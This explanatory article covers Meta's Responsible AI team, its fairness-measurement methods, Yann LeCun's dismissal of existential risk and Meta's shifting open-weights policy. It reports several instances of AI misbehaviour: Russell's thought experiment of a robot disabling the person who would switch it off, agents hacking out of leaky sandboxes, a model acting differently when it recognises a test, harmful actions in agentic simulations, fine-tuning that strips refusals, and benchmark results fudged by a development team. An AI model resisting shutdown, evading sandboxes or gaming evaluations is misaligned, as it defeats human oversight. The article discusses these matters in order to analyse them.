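# Meta's Responsible AI team and the company's position on AI risk and open models

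## What did Meta's Responsible AI team do, and why did it concentrate on fairness?

The Responsible AI team (RAI) was Meta's central group for work on fairness, transparency and related questions in its AI systems. It grew out of a small laboratory that the company, then called Facebook, started in 2018. Meta dispersed the team in November 2023, which some commentators took as proof that safety had become a lower priority. Whether they were right depends on what RAI had been doing, because "safety" covers several kinds of work and the team did only some of them.

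The commentators came mostly from two camps, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers and advocates are concerned mainly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. People in AI safety are concerned mainly with severe misuse of advanced AI and with loss of control over it. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They also argue over open weights, which are a model's learned parameters, published for download. Some developers, including Meta, publish theirs, usually without the training data and often under a restrictive licence. RAI specialised in algorithmic fairness, which means measuring and reducing unjustified differences in how an automated system treats groups of people.

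### From a five-person lab to a bias team

Karen Hao's investigation for MIT Technology Review, *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), gives the fullest account of how the team began. In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had secretly taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. In the aftermath Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to form a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero Candela had led the group that spread machine learning through Facebook's products. His Society and AI Lab (SAIL) started in April 2018 with five people from different parts of the company.

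The lab's early ideas went well beyond bias. A former leader in Facebook's AI organisation recalled a proposal to reduce political polarisation by using software that interprets opinions in text to identify comments with extreme views. Facebook would hide these comments by default but let users reveal them. Members also hoped the lab would become a hub for evaluating the company's AI projects, with the power to stop any that broke its guidelines. The lab had little money for these plans. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and some of the lab's proposals would have slowed growth.

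Isabel Kloumann, a founding member of the lab, had brought an early tool for measuring bias in AI models. In late August 2018, before the midterm elections, Trump and other Republicans increasingly accused Facebook and other platforms of suppressing conservative voices, and Trump spread the hashtag #StopTheBias in a tweet. On 20 September, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the lab's creation. Zuckerberg wanted to know about bias in AI and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. Bias became the lab's top priority, and the lab received more money and staff. In 2020, it merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI.

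Sources disagree about when the team began because the lab dates from 2018 and the merger from 2020. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of a Business Insider report from October 2023, gives the later date and describes a team that grew from an initial 30 people to nearly 40. The company's own usage supports the earlier date, since two of the team's managers wrote in Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021) that the team had existed for several years.

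### Did growth decide the agenda?

Hao thought the team concentrated on fairness because that work did not threaten Facebook's growth. In her account, Zuckerberg wanted growth above all, and changes to the ranking of posts threatened it. A task force that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, set up in 2017 had found that reducing polarisation would lower engagement, the company's measure of how much people use the site. The task force acknowledged that some of its own proposals were "antigrowth", and Facebook did not adopt most of them. Measuring bias did not require changing the ranking system's goal, and it might forestall regulation, since Schroepfer expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination soon. Facebook disputed this explanation, and a spokesperson told Hao that the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

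The timing supports Hao's account, at least of what set off the 2018 change. But Facebook did not grant her an interview with Zuckerberg, so his motive is inferred from the sequence of events and from what employees told her, often anonymously. Growth also cannot be the whole explanation, because Kloumann's tool predated the September meeting and Quiñonero Candela had been reading about algorithmic fairness at a time when AI researchers were paying it growing attention. Most likely, the lab had several interests and Zuckerberg funded the one that suited the company.

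Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran Parity, a start-up advising firms on responsible AI, read the team's documentation for Hao and found the work "oddly removed from Facebook as a product". She was surprised that the company would discuss fairness and inclusivity but leave out "the very real issues happening today". By then Facebook had admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. When Hao asked about misinformation, Quiñonero Candela said that it was the job of other teams and that RAI could not feasibly study everything. Hao reviewed a list of the company's other projects in this area and found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. A spokesperson said that the work was spread across many teams. Chowdhury's objection came from AI ethics and did not involve existential risk. She thought that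 RAI had picked the wrong present harms to work on.

### How the fairness method worked

On 11 March 2021, the day Hao's article appeared, Facebook (2021) presented a paper on the team's approach. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sorts questions of fairness by who should answer them. Product leaders should answer product questions, which concern goals, such as whose interests a system should favour when they conflict. Policy questions concern the written rules, such as whether a ban on bullying covers the kinds of abuse that a particular minority suffers. Implementation questions concern whether models and human labellers apply the chosen rules and trade-offs equally to everyone. Only implementation is an empirical matter that a team of engineers can measure.

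Take a system that removes posts when their estimated risk passes a threshold. It can err by removing a harmless post (a false positive) or by leaving up one that breaks the rules (a false negative). If a false negative is $c$ times as bad as a false positive, the total cost at threshold $t$ is

$$\text{cost}(t) = FP(t) + c \cdot FN(t)$$

Raising the threshold slightly spares the posts that sit right at it. If a share $p$ of those posts breaks the rules, the change saves $1-p$ in wrongful removals and adds $c \cdot p$ in missed violations. The best threshold is where the two balance, which gives

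$$p = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

Bakalar and colleagues call this $p$ the implied threshold. When a missed cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, a doctor should treat everyone whose risk exceeds 20%. When wrongly filtering a post is ten times as bad as letting spam through, $c$ is 0.1 and the filter should remove a post only if the probability that it is spam exceeds about 91%. The formula does not include the number of cases in each group, so if errors are equally bad whichever group they affect, both groups should face the same implied threshold. An analyst can also use the formula in reverse to work out, from an existing system's decisions, the trade-off it is in effect applying.

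Suppose a platform automatically removes every post with a risk score of 0.8 or more, and an analyst looks at posts from two groups of users that scored almost exactly 0.8.

| Invented figures, posts scoring about 0.8 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 100 | 100 |
| Posts that break the rules, according to labellers | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless posts that the system removes | 10 | 40 |
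| Missed violations that weigh as much as one wrongful removal | 9 | 1.5 |

Every post has the same score, yet the system removes group A's posts only when they are 90% likely to break the rules and group B's when they are 60% likely. Unless someone chose that difference on purpose, the model seems to overestimate the risk of group B's posts, perhaps because it had too little training data. But if experts recheck the labels and find that 30 of group B's 40 "harmless" posts do break the rules, the rate is 90% for both groups. In that case the model has treated the groups alike, and the labellers have been too lenient with group B. It is also possible that the labels are right and the two rates match, but the written rule bans a word that is an insult in group A and a friendly greeting in group B. Neither measurement would reveal that problem, and only the people who write the rules could fix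 it, because everyone is applying the rule correctly.

In practice few posts land exactly on the threshold, so the team fitted a regression line to the posts around it, giving more weight to the nearest, and read off the rate of violations where the line crosses the threshold. Labellers are harder to assess because they give only a yes or a no. For them Bakalar and colleagues borrowed signal detection theory, a psychological model of judgement from the 1940s and 1950s. It assumes that a labeller forms an impression of how much a post looks like a violation, and reports the post once the impression passes a personal threshold. Impressions of harmless posts follow one bell curve, and impressions of violating posts follow another of the same width, further up the scale. With expert verdicts standing in for the truth, the labellers' rates of false positives (FPR) and false negatives (FNR) yield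 both the threshold $t$ and the distance $d'$ between the curves:

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into a position along it. A small $d'$ means that labellers struggle to tell one group's good posts from its bad ones. Combining $t$ and $d'$ with the overall share of violating posts gives an implied threshold, which shows how strict the labellers are and can be compared with the table above. The calculation does not show why $d'$ is small. The posts may be hard to judge, or labellers may rush because they care little about mistakes affecting that group. Facebook also often did not know its users' race, religion or sexual orientation, so the team could not run the analysis for some groups.

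A real case similar to the invented one came from India's 2019 general election, when Facebook used a classifier to find posts about civic matters for human reviewers to check first. Quiñonero Candela explained the fairness problem in *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, an episode of the machine-learning podcast Gradient Dissent. If the classifier overestimated the chance that a post was civic in one language and underestimated it in another, speakers of the second would get less protection from misinformation than they should. The team therefore wanted a score of 0.6 to mean a roughly 60% chance in any language. It compared languages and regions because it had no data on caste or religion and saw dangers in collecting any. Quiñonero Candela said someone might reasonably prefer a different standard, such as a minimum quality for every group or extra protection for groups with a history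 of disadvantage. He thought engineers should raise the choice of standard but leave the decision to others.

Bakalar and colleagues reject equal error rates as a default, though many fairness researchers would ask for them. In their cancer example, a doctor who treats everyone above 20% risk misses 22% of the women's cancers and 43% of the men's, because more of the men's cancers occur among low-risk patients. Closing the gap would mean giving more men needless treatment or leaving more women untreated. On a social network, equal error rates would usually require more leniency towards the group that posts more bullying. Trolls could exploit this by flooding the site with obvious abuse. The system would catch nearly all of it, which would lower their group's rate of missed violations. To make the rates equal again, the system would have to let through more of their subtler abuse.

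The team's guidance on political misinformation followed the same logic as the paper. If conservatives post more misinformation, a fair model flags more conservative posts, and the same goes for liberals. Hao reported, however, that staff under Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told her that Kaplan's staff once stopped the release of a model for detecting medical misinformation, even though it had made anti-vaccine campaigns reach noticeably fewer people. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern, and many of the incidents in Hao's article happened before Facebook adopted the Responsible AI team's tool.

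That tool, Fairness Flow, grew out of Kloumann's prototype and measured both models and labels. RAI could offer it to other teams but could not make them use it. In July 2020 outside auditors reported in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* that use was voluntary, that some teams had no access, and that Facebook had applied the tool only a limited number of times. They wanted such checks to be mandatory across the company. In March 2021 Facebook still described the tool as optional and left a requirement for comprehensive fairness assessments to some later date. Ellery Roberts Biddle, of the non-profit Ranking Digital Rights, raised a more basic doubt with Hao, asking whether recommending extremist groups to everybody equally would be fair. In the terms of *Fairness On The Ground*, this is a question about the product, which measuring error rates cannot settle.

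### Housing ads

Work on advertising went further because the company faced legal action. To settle discrimination claims by civil rights groups and others, Facebook in 2019 stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. The change restricted advertisers but not Facebook's own algorithm, which picks who in an advertiser's chosen audience sees the ad. In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged that this delivery step also discriminated. In December researchers at Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn published evidence that one of Facebook's replacement targeting tools could still produce biased audiences, even without data on protected characteristics. The auditors complained that Facebook was taking too long.

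The eventual remedy, the Variance Reduction System, was part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice. In a progress report on Responsible AI, Meta (2023) said it had begun to roll out the system for housing ads and planned to extend it to job and credit ads. While an ad runs, the system regularly compares the age, gender and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of the audience the advertiser selected. If the two differ widely, the system adjusts delivery to narrow the gap, learning by trial and error which adjustments work. It receives only aggregate figures, never an individual's race. Meta estimated race with a privacy-protecting version of a statistical method that uses surnames and location. Alao, Bogen and colleagues (2021) had set out the company's plans for such measurements in *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race*.

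The case supports half of Hao's explanation. Legal pressure led Meta to build fairness work into a product, and according to Benzinga, Jerome Pesenti, a former head of Meta's AI group, said a wider shift in the team towards compliance happened in 2022. But the Variance Reduction System also interferes with ad delivery, which is how Meta makes its money, so work on bias did interfere with the business at least once.

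### The five pillars and the meaning of "safety"

In June 2021 the company grouped its responsible AI work under five pillars: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. Facebook (2021) described this work as spread across the company, with separate teams for data privacy, enforcing content rules and anticipating the harms of new products. RAI's work included Fairness Flow, advice to product teams, a framework for assessing the impact of AI systems, and standard documentation for models.

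The documentation grew into system cards, which are public explanations of how a whole AI system, which may combine many models, works. Meta reported a prototype in January 2023. RAI later released more than 20 cards on the systems that recommend content on Facebook and Instagram. Benzinga relayed some insiders' view that this took too long.

Work on catastrophic risk would have belonged under the robustness and safety pillar, but there was none. The pillar's stated aim was for AI systems to behave "safely and as intended" even under attack. An internal red team, a group that plays the attacker, tested the systems that detect harmful content. Facebook also released Captum, software for seeing which features drive a model's output, and AugLy, which helps models cope with irrelevant changes to their data. It developed ways to detect when a model's predictions get worse because the world has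 changed, and it ran public competitions to detect deepfakes and hateful memes. In all this work, the threat was someone getting a harmful post past a filter.

Facebook did not mention AI helping people build weapons, loss of control over an AI system, or human extinction in its account of the pillar. Meta did not mention them either in its progress report of January 2023, which RAI's director, Esteban Arcaute, signed with the managing director of FAIR, the company's fundamental AI research laboratory. RAI may have discussed such risks internally, but its main publications contain no work on them. The report does touch on large language models. Meta had shared OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, with outside researchers, along with its code and an account of how the company built it, and said in the report that it did so because openness would help the wider field make such systems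 safer.

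## Why did Yann LeCun dismiss existential risk, and did the fairness team share his view?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, often talked about the catastrophic risks that RAI's main publications left out. He had built FAIR in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He did not run RAI, and his opinions were not company policy. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio warned that advanced AI might be catastrophic. When CBS asked Hinton about AI wiping out humanity, he answered, "That's not inconceivable." In June of that year, LeCun told the BBC that the idea of a superintelligent machine escaping human control was "preposterously ridiculous", as Mogg reported in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

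### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun's oldest argument is that intelligence does not make a machine want power. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set it out in September 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They defined intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection, they wrote, whereas AI systems have only the goals that people give them. They added that even among animals, dominance does not follow from intelligence. Orangutans are clever but live largely alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. LeCun still cited orangutans in 2023, when he told TIME, in *Yann LeCun*, that there was "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over".

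The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the 2019 article in an online discussion preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. With probability $p$, a person will switch it off before it succeeds, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is $1-p$ if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does. Pressing is better however small $p$ is, even though nobody gave the robot a drive to survive or gain power. This is an example of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal makes survival and power useful as means.

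Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan in practice, since they might retaliate. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. Both objections fit into Russell's example. Let $q$ be the chance that the attack backfires and the coffee never arrives, and let $c$ be a penalty that the designers attach to harming someone. The robot now gains from pressing the button only if

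$$1-q-c > 1-p, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad q+c < p$$

Russell had set $q$ and $c$ to zero, while Zador expected $q$ to be large and LeCun expected designers to make $c$ large. The example refutes the claim that a machine needs a drive to dominate before it will seek power. LeCun said he understood this but thought it would matter only if people smart enough to build superintelligence were foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives". LeCun's case therefore depends on the safeguards, and it depends on them more as machines improve, because a more capable machine is less likely to fail when it attacks.

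LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once the coffee had arrived, that its handlers could add new terms to its objective, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing power. Bengio took Russell to be worried that such guard machines would carry weapons and might have faulty objectives themselves. Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, but that Russell was not, given what was at stake.

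### Can engineers make the objectives safe?

In the TIME interview, LeCun proposed hard-wiring objectives into each system so that, by design, it could not produce an output that violated them. He said that writing these objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and that engineers would improve the machines gradually, as they had improved airliners over decades. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that made flying safe. Trial and error would be far more dangerous with a technology whose first serious failure might be impossible to correct.

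Bengio raised this problem in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Developers give an AI a goal $G$ and a safety specification $S$, which only approximates what they find unacceptable. If the AI can easily achieve $G$ under every reasonable reading of $S$, there is no conflict. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find readings of $S$ that fit the wording but defeat the purpose. Companies' lawyers do this with legislation, and governments patch the loopholes afterwards. Bengio doubted that people would get many chances to patch the loopholes that a superintelligent system found. He also pointed out that engineers design how a modern AI learns rather than writing its behaviour directly, and that what it learns is hard to inspect.

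In 2019 LeCun gave Facebook as an example of a company correcting its objective. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He added that the new objective still served a corporation built to maximise profit. Hao's reporting that Facebook declined to adopt anti-polarisation proposals supports Russell on this last point.

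LeCun also cited testing as a reason to dismiss existential risk. In June 2023 he said that people were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems that nobody had tested thoroughly in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done what people asked of them and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

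He may well be right about the cause. But his 2023 assurance assumed that developers would be competent, and bad sandboxes at a leading developer count against it. The hack makes it harder to take good safeguards for granted. It does not show that Russell's scenario will happen, since it was nowhere near a takeover and no existing system has infinite power.

Bengio has since become more hopeful about the technical problem. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his work at LawZero, which he helped to create, had made him "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. That is close to LeCun's position on what is possible. They still differ on what companies will do. Bengio argued in 2024 that safety and profit often conflict and that developers easily persuade themselves they will find a solution in time.

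### The forecast about language models

LeCun was also relaxed because he had a low opinion of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In June 2023 he described them as brittle, prone to making things up and hard to control, and said any guardrails might be easy to get round. He told Kahn and other journalists that those who called the models unsafe were right, but that the models were "not the future". He predicted that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon them for better algorithms. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, but by another route. His first step was I-JEPA, which learns by predicting abstract descriptions of the hidden parts of an image instead of filling in each pixel.

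LeCun said Hinton worried more than he did because Hinton thought language models were smarter and closer to human-level AI. Bengio replied that what matters is what a system can do, whether or not it is intelligent in a human way. He wrote that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. He also argued that a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything. If it equalled the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and these could quickly build something more capable.

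The forecast that developers would abandon language models was wrong. They have used them to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the results of 2026, which include the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős and a proof in September of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with its model Claude. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations that support Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirmed it the next day. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that Alpöge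 had guided the model for months. That is a fair point about how much Claude could have done alone, but it doesn't make the forecast correct.

LeCun now makes a narrower claim. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech trade show in Paris in 2026 that language models were useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but offered no path to human-level intelligence. At another event that year he called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data, a weakness that French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* links to the lack of domestic robots. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that LeCun said in Seoul in October that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have built up, except in mathematics and software.

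He may be right that language models will never understand the physical world well, but a system can break into computers without eyes or hands, and Bengio's scenario requires skill at AI research, much of which is mathematics and software. In Seoul LeCun also said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In 2023 he had doubted that any guardrails would hold and counted instead on the models disappearing.

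### Regulation as protection for large companies

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft supported new agencies that would license the training of very large models. LeCun thought this was a terrible idea. He said its corporate backers wanted to quash competition from open-source models and from start-ups with less money. He also thought the discussion was premature, and told Kahn and the others in Paris that asking about AI safety at that point was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. By 2026 his main target was Anthropic, which he accused at VivaTech of lobbying to make open source effectively illegal. He compared restricting AI models to how the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press.

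Bengio replied that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. A government that waited until it knew the design might therefore act too late. He also saw vested interests on the other side, among wealthy people and technology lobbies who profit from moving fast. Kahn thought it was probably no coincidence that LeCun's employer favoured open models, and LeCun admitted to TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent". LeCun's warning about competition deserves weight when governments design rules, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, because licensing could entrench large companies even if the danger were real.

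### Leaving Meta

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025, and the reasons he has given concern research and management. In November, Smith (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to launch a start-up. After a restructuring that year, LeCun reported to Alexandr Wang, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Wang, who had founded the data-labelling company Scale AI, led Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the unit that builds Meta's Muse models.

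LeCun later said that the team behind Llama 4, a language model that Meta released in April 2025, had "fudged" its test results a little by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved, The Decoder reported. At VivaTech, LeCun added that another new group, TBD Lab, had drawn FAIR into short-term work and that there was talk of restricting publications. He said he remained on good terms with Zuckerberg, who had backed his research on models of the physical world. LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he co-founded to pursue that research.

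LeCun's views on risk did not soften. In May 2026 he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they were making some high school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). That autumn he told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. He called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Meta's commercial interests cannot fully explain LeCun's argument about dominance, because he published it before the company had any Llama models to release and has kept to it since he left. However, he now has a new interest of his own, since AMI Labs is betting on a successor to language models.

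### How far LeCun stood from fairness researchers

In June 2020 LeCun argued publicly with Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team. On 20 June a Twitter user posted an image of a white man that PULSE, a Duke University model that sharpens blurred faces, had generated from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. LeCun commented that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that if it had trained on a dataset from Senegal it would make everyone look African. Gebru objected, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias", as Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) recounts.

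LeCun responded in 17 tweets, saying that he had been talking only about PULSE and that bias could also come from a system's features, architecture, objective or use. But he maintained that data was now the main source, because modern networks learn for themselves which features to look for. The Gradient collected the replies, including a counterexample from El Mahdi El Mhamdi. In his example, a system trained on the whole American population to minimise one measure of error makes almost everyone look white. Minimising a different measure might make more people look Black, even with the same data.

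Gebru's disagreement went beyond the technical point. VentureBeat reported that in a tutorial she had urged LeCun to watch, she said fairness is "about society as well", not only about datasets and mathematics. LeCun's call for a "non-emotional" discussion worsened the dispute, and many women in AI read it as sexist. On 25 June he told Gebru that he admired her work and was sorry that his way of communicating had become the story. She answered that it had become the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's vice president of AI, also apologised, and LeCun left Twitter that Sunday.

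RAI's published method was closer to Gebru's position in one respect, since Bakalar and colleagues treated fairness as more than a matter of data and measurement. When LeCun and Zador listed the real risks in 2019, they included autonomous weapons, failures in life-critical systems, job losses and wealth inequality, but not discrimination.

Some ethics researchers nevertheless agreed with LeCun about extinction. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit, told ABC News in July 2023 that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) reproduces her remarks. She said that current systems worked much like applied statistics and had no capacity for deeper understanding, empathy or sentience. Their reasons overlapped, since LeCun also thought that language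 models were shallow. But he expected superhuman machines, trusted engineers to keep them safe and predicted "a new renaissance for humanity". Myers West objected to exaggerated claims about existing systems, and her objection did not depend on his optimism. It is also open to Bengio's reply that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or understanding things as people do.

Critics have asked Bengio to stop discussing catastrophic risks because this draws attention away from existing harms to human rights. He replied that nobody asks campaigners to drop climate change for the sake of child labour, and he also wants more attention for threats to democracy and human rights. His example shows that a person can take both kinds of harm seriously. Zuckerberg had chosen RAI's priority, so the team's subject doesn't show what its members believed about extinction. It is unknown whether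 they sided with LeCun, Bengio or neither.

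## Why did Meta release model weights, and when did it hold them back?

LeCun argued for open models, but Zuckerberg had the final say over what Meta released. The company began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, but kept its first Muse model closed in April 2026. Since August 2026, it has opened some models while keeping its most capable ones closed.

### What people can do with weights

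A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can screen requests and answers, keep records, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model at any time. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on hardware they choose. The developer's filters and monitoring don't come with the weights, because they are separate programs on its servers.

Released weights retain a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads them can train the model further. This can be useful to a hospital, for example, which could adapt a model to its medical records without sending them to another company. But the same process can teach a model to stop refusing. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a "helpful-only" version that never went through alignment training, which the company uses to measure what the model can do without refusing.

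A release is also permanent. Meta can switch off a hosted model if it finds a dangerous flaw, but once it has released a model, it can only stop offering the download, and everyone else's copies keep working. At one byte per parameter, Meta's largest open model takes up about 816 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online about a week later.

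### From open Llama to closed Muse

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. It was free for most businesses, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence. Zuckerberg made his fullest case for releasing model weights in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. He wrote that businesses wanted models they could adapt, run themselves and trust with private data. He also wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a rival's AI as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps, and that giving models away cost Meta little because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He argued that openness was safer because more people could inspect an open model for faults, hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway, and large institutions with more computing power could keep small-scale attackers in check.

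A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg was more guarded. He wrote that superintelligence would raise unspecified "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The Decoder took this to mean that Meta would probably not release its most advanced models. Meta's commercial position had also changed by then. Llama 4 had disappointed, and in June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI and made Wang its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

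Muse Spark followed on 8 April 2026. The Decoder described it as Meta's first model without open weights. People could use it only through Meta's own products, which worried developers who had built on Llama. In July Meta added an API, which lets outside software send requests to the hosted model.

| Date | Model | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers |
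| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open weights |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights, up to 405 billion parameters |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's own products only |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta's products and API |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, 30 billion parameters |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | API and Muse Code, Meta's coding product |
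| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | API and Muse Code |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, 816 billion parameters |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | API |

### How the risk framework leads to a decision

In 2025, Meta published the Frontier AI Framework, its first rules for releasing its most advanced models. They covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the day Muse Spark launched, announced a broader and stricter version. The new rules added loss of control, meaning that people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. LeCun, who had left Meta a few months earlier, had called this danger preposterous, but Meta was now testing for it.

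Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff start from a catastrophe and work out how a model could help cause it. Meta calls these possibilities threat scenarios. In one, a small group with little skill succeeds at complex biological work. Staff then test the model, usually without its safeguards, and rate its risk. They rate it "moderate or lower" if the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario, and "high" if deploying it could. They rate it "critical" if merely continuing to develop the model could contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it would uniquely enable one and no safeguard could deal with the risk.

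Meta can release a model rated high risk only after adding safeguards and checking that they reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk then approves the model, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. As chief AI officer, Wang can therefore approve the release of models that his own unit built.

Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. The model did substantially better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and Meta could not rule out that an unprotected version would help someone obtain a weapon. The company therefore trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, built ways to detect and deter people who kept trying, and began monitoring for suspicious patterns of use over long periods. In one test, the protected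 assistant refused 98% of hazardous biology requests, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These results may overstate Meta's advantage because it tested its own complete assistant but tested its rivals' models through APIs, which can lack the protections of their consumer products.

With these safeguards, Meta judged the residual risk to be moderate or lower. By Meta's own reasoning, the April findings applied only to a hosted assistant and could not have justified an open release, because the company must see what users do to detect persistent misuse and monitor long-term behaviour. It skipped tests in which an attacker retrains the model for harm, on the grounds that users would not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a well-resourced group develop a new biological weapon, because that danger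 mattered less for an assistant without an API.

One set of results does favour openness. Meta tested the most difficult practical steps towards a biological weapon, and Muse Spark scored 50 while an unnamed open model scored 56.3. Both scored 92 on the operational side of an attack, and Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. If attackers can already download a similar model, withholding another prevents less harm. But when Meta decides which catastrophes its framework should cover, it asks what people could do without any general-purpose AI, and by that standard the existence of one dangerous open model does not justify releasing another.

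Meta rated the other two risks moderate or lower, partly because of Muse Spark's limited capabilities. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges in a hacking test called Cybench, while Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta then found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. In simulations where models act on their own, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Meta said this test was not yet relevant to its assistant, which could not act that independently. Within months, outside developers could connect the model to tools, and Meta assessed it again under the same framework, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

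### The return to open weights

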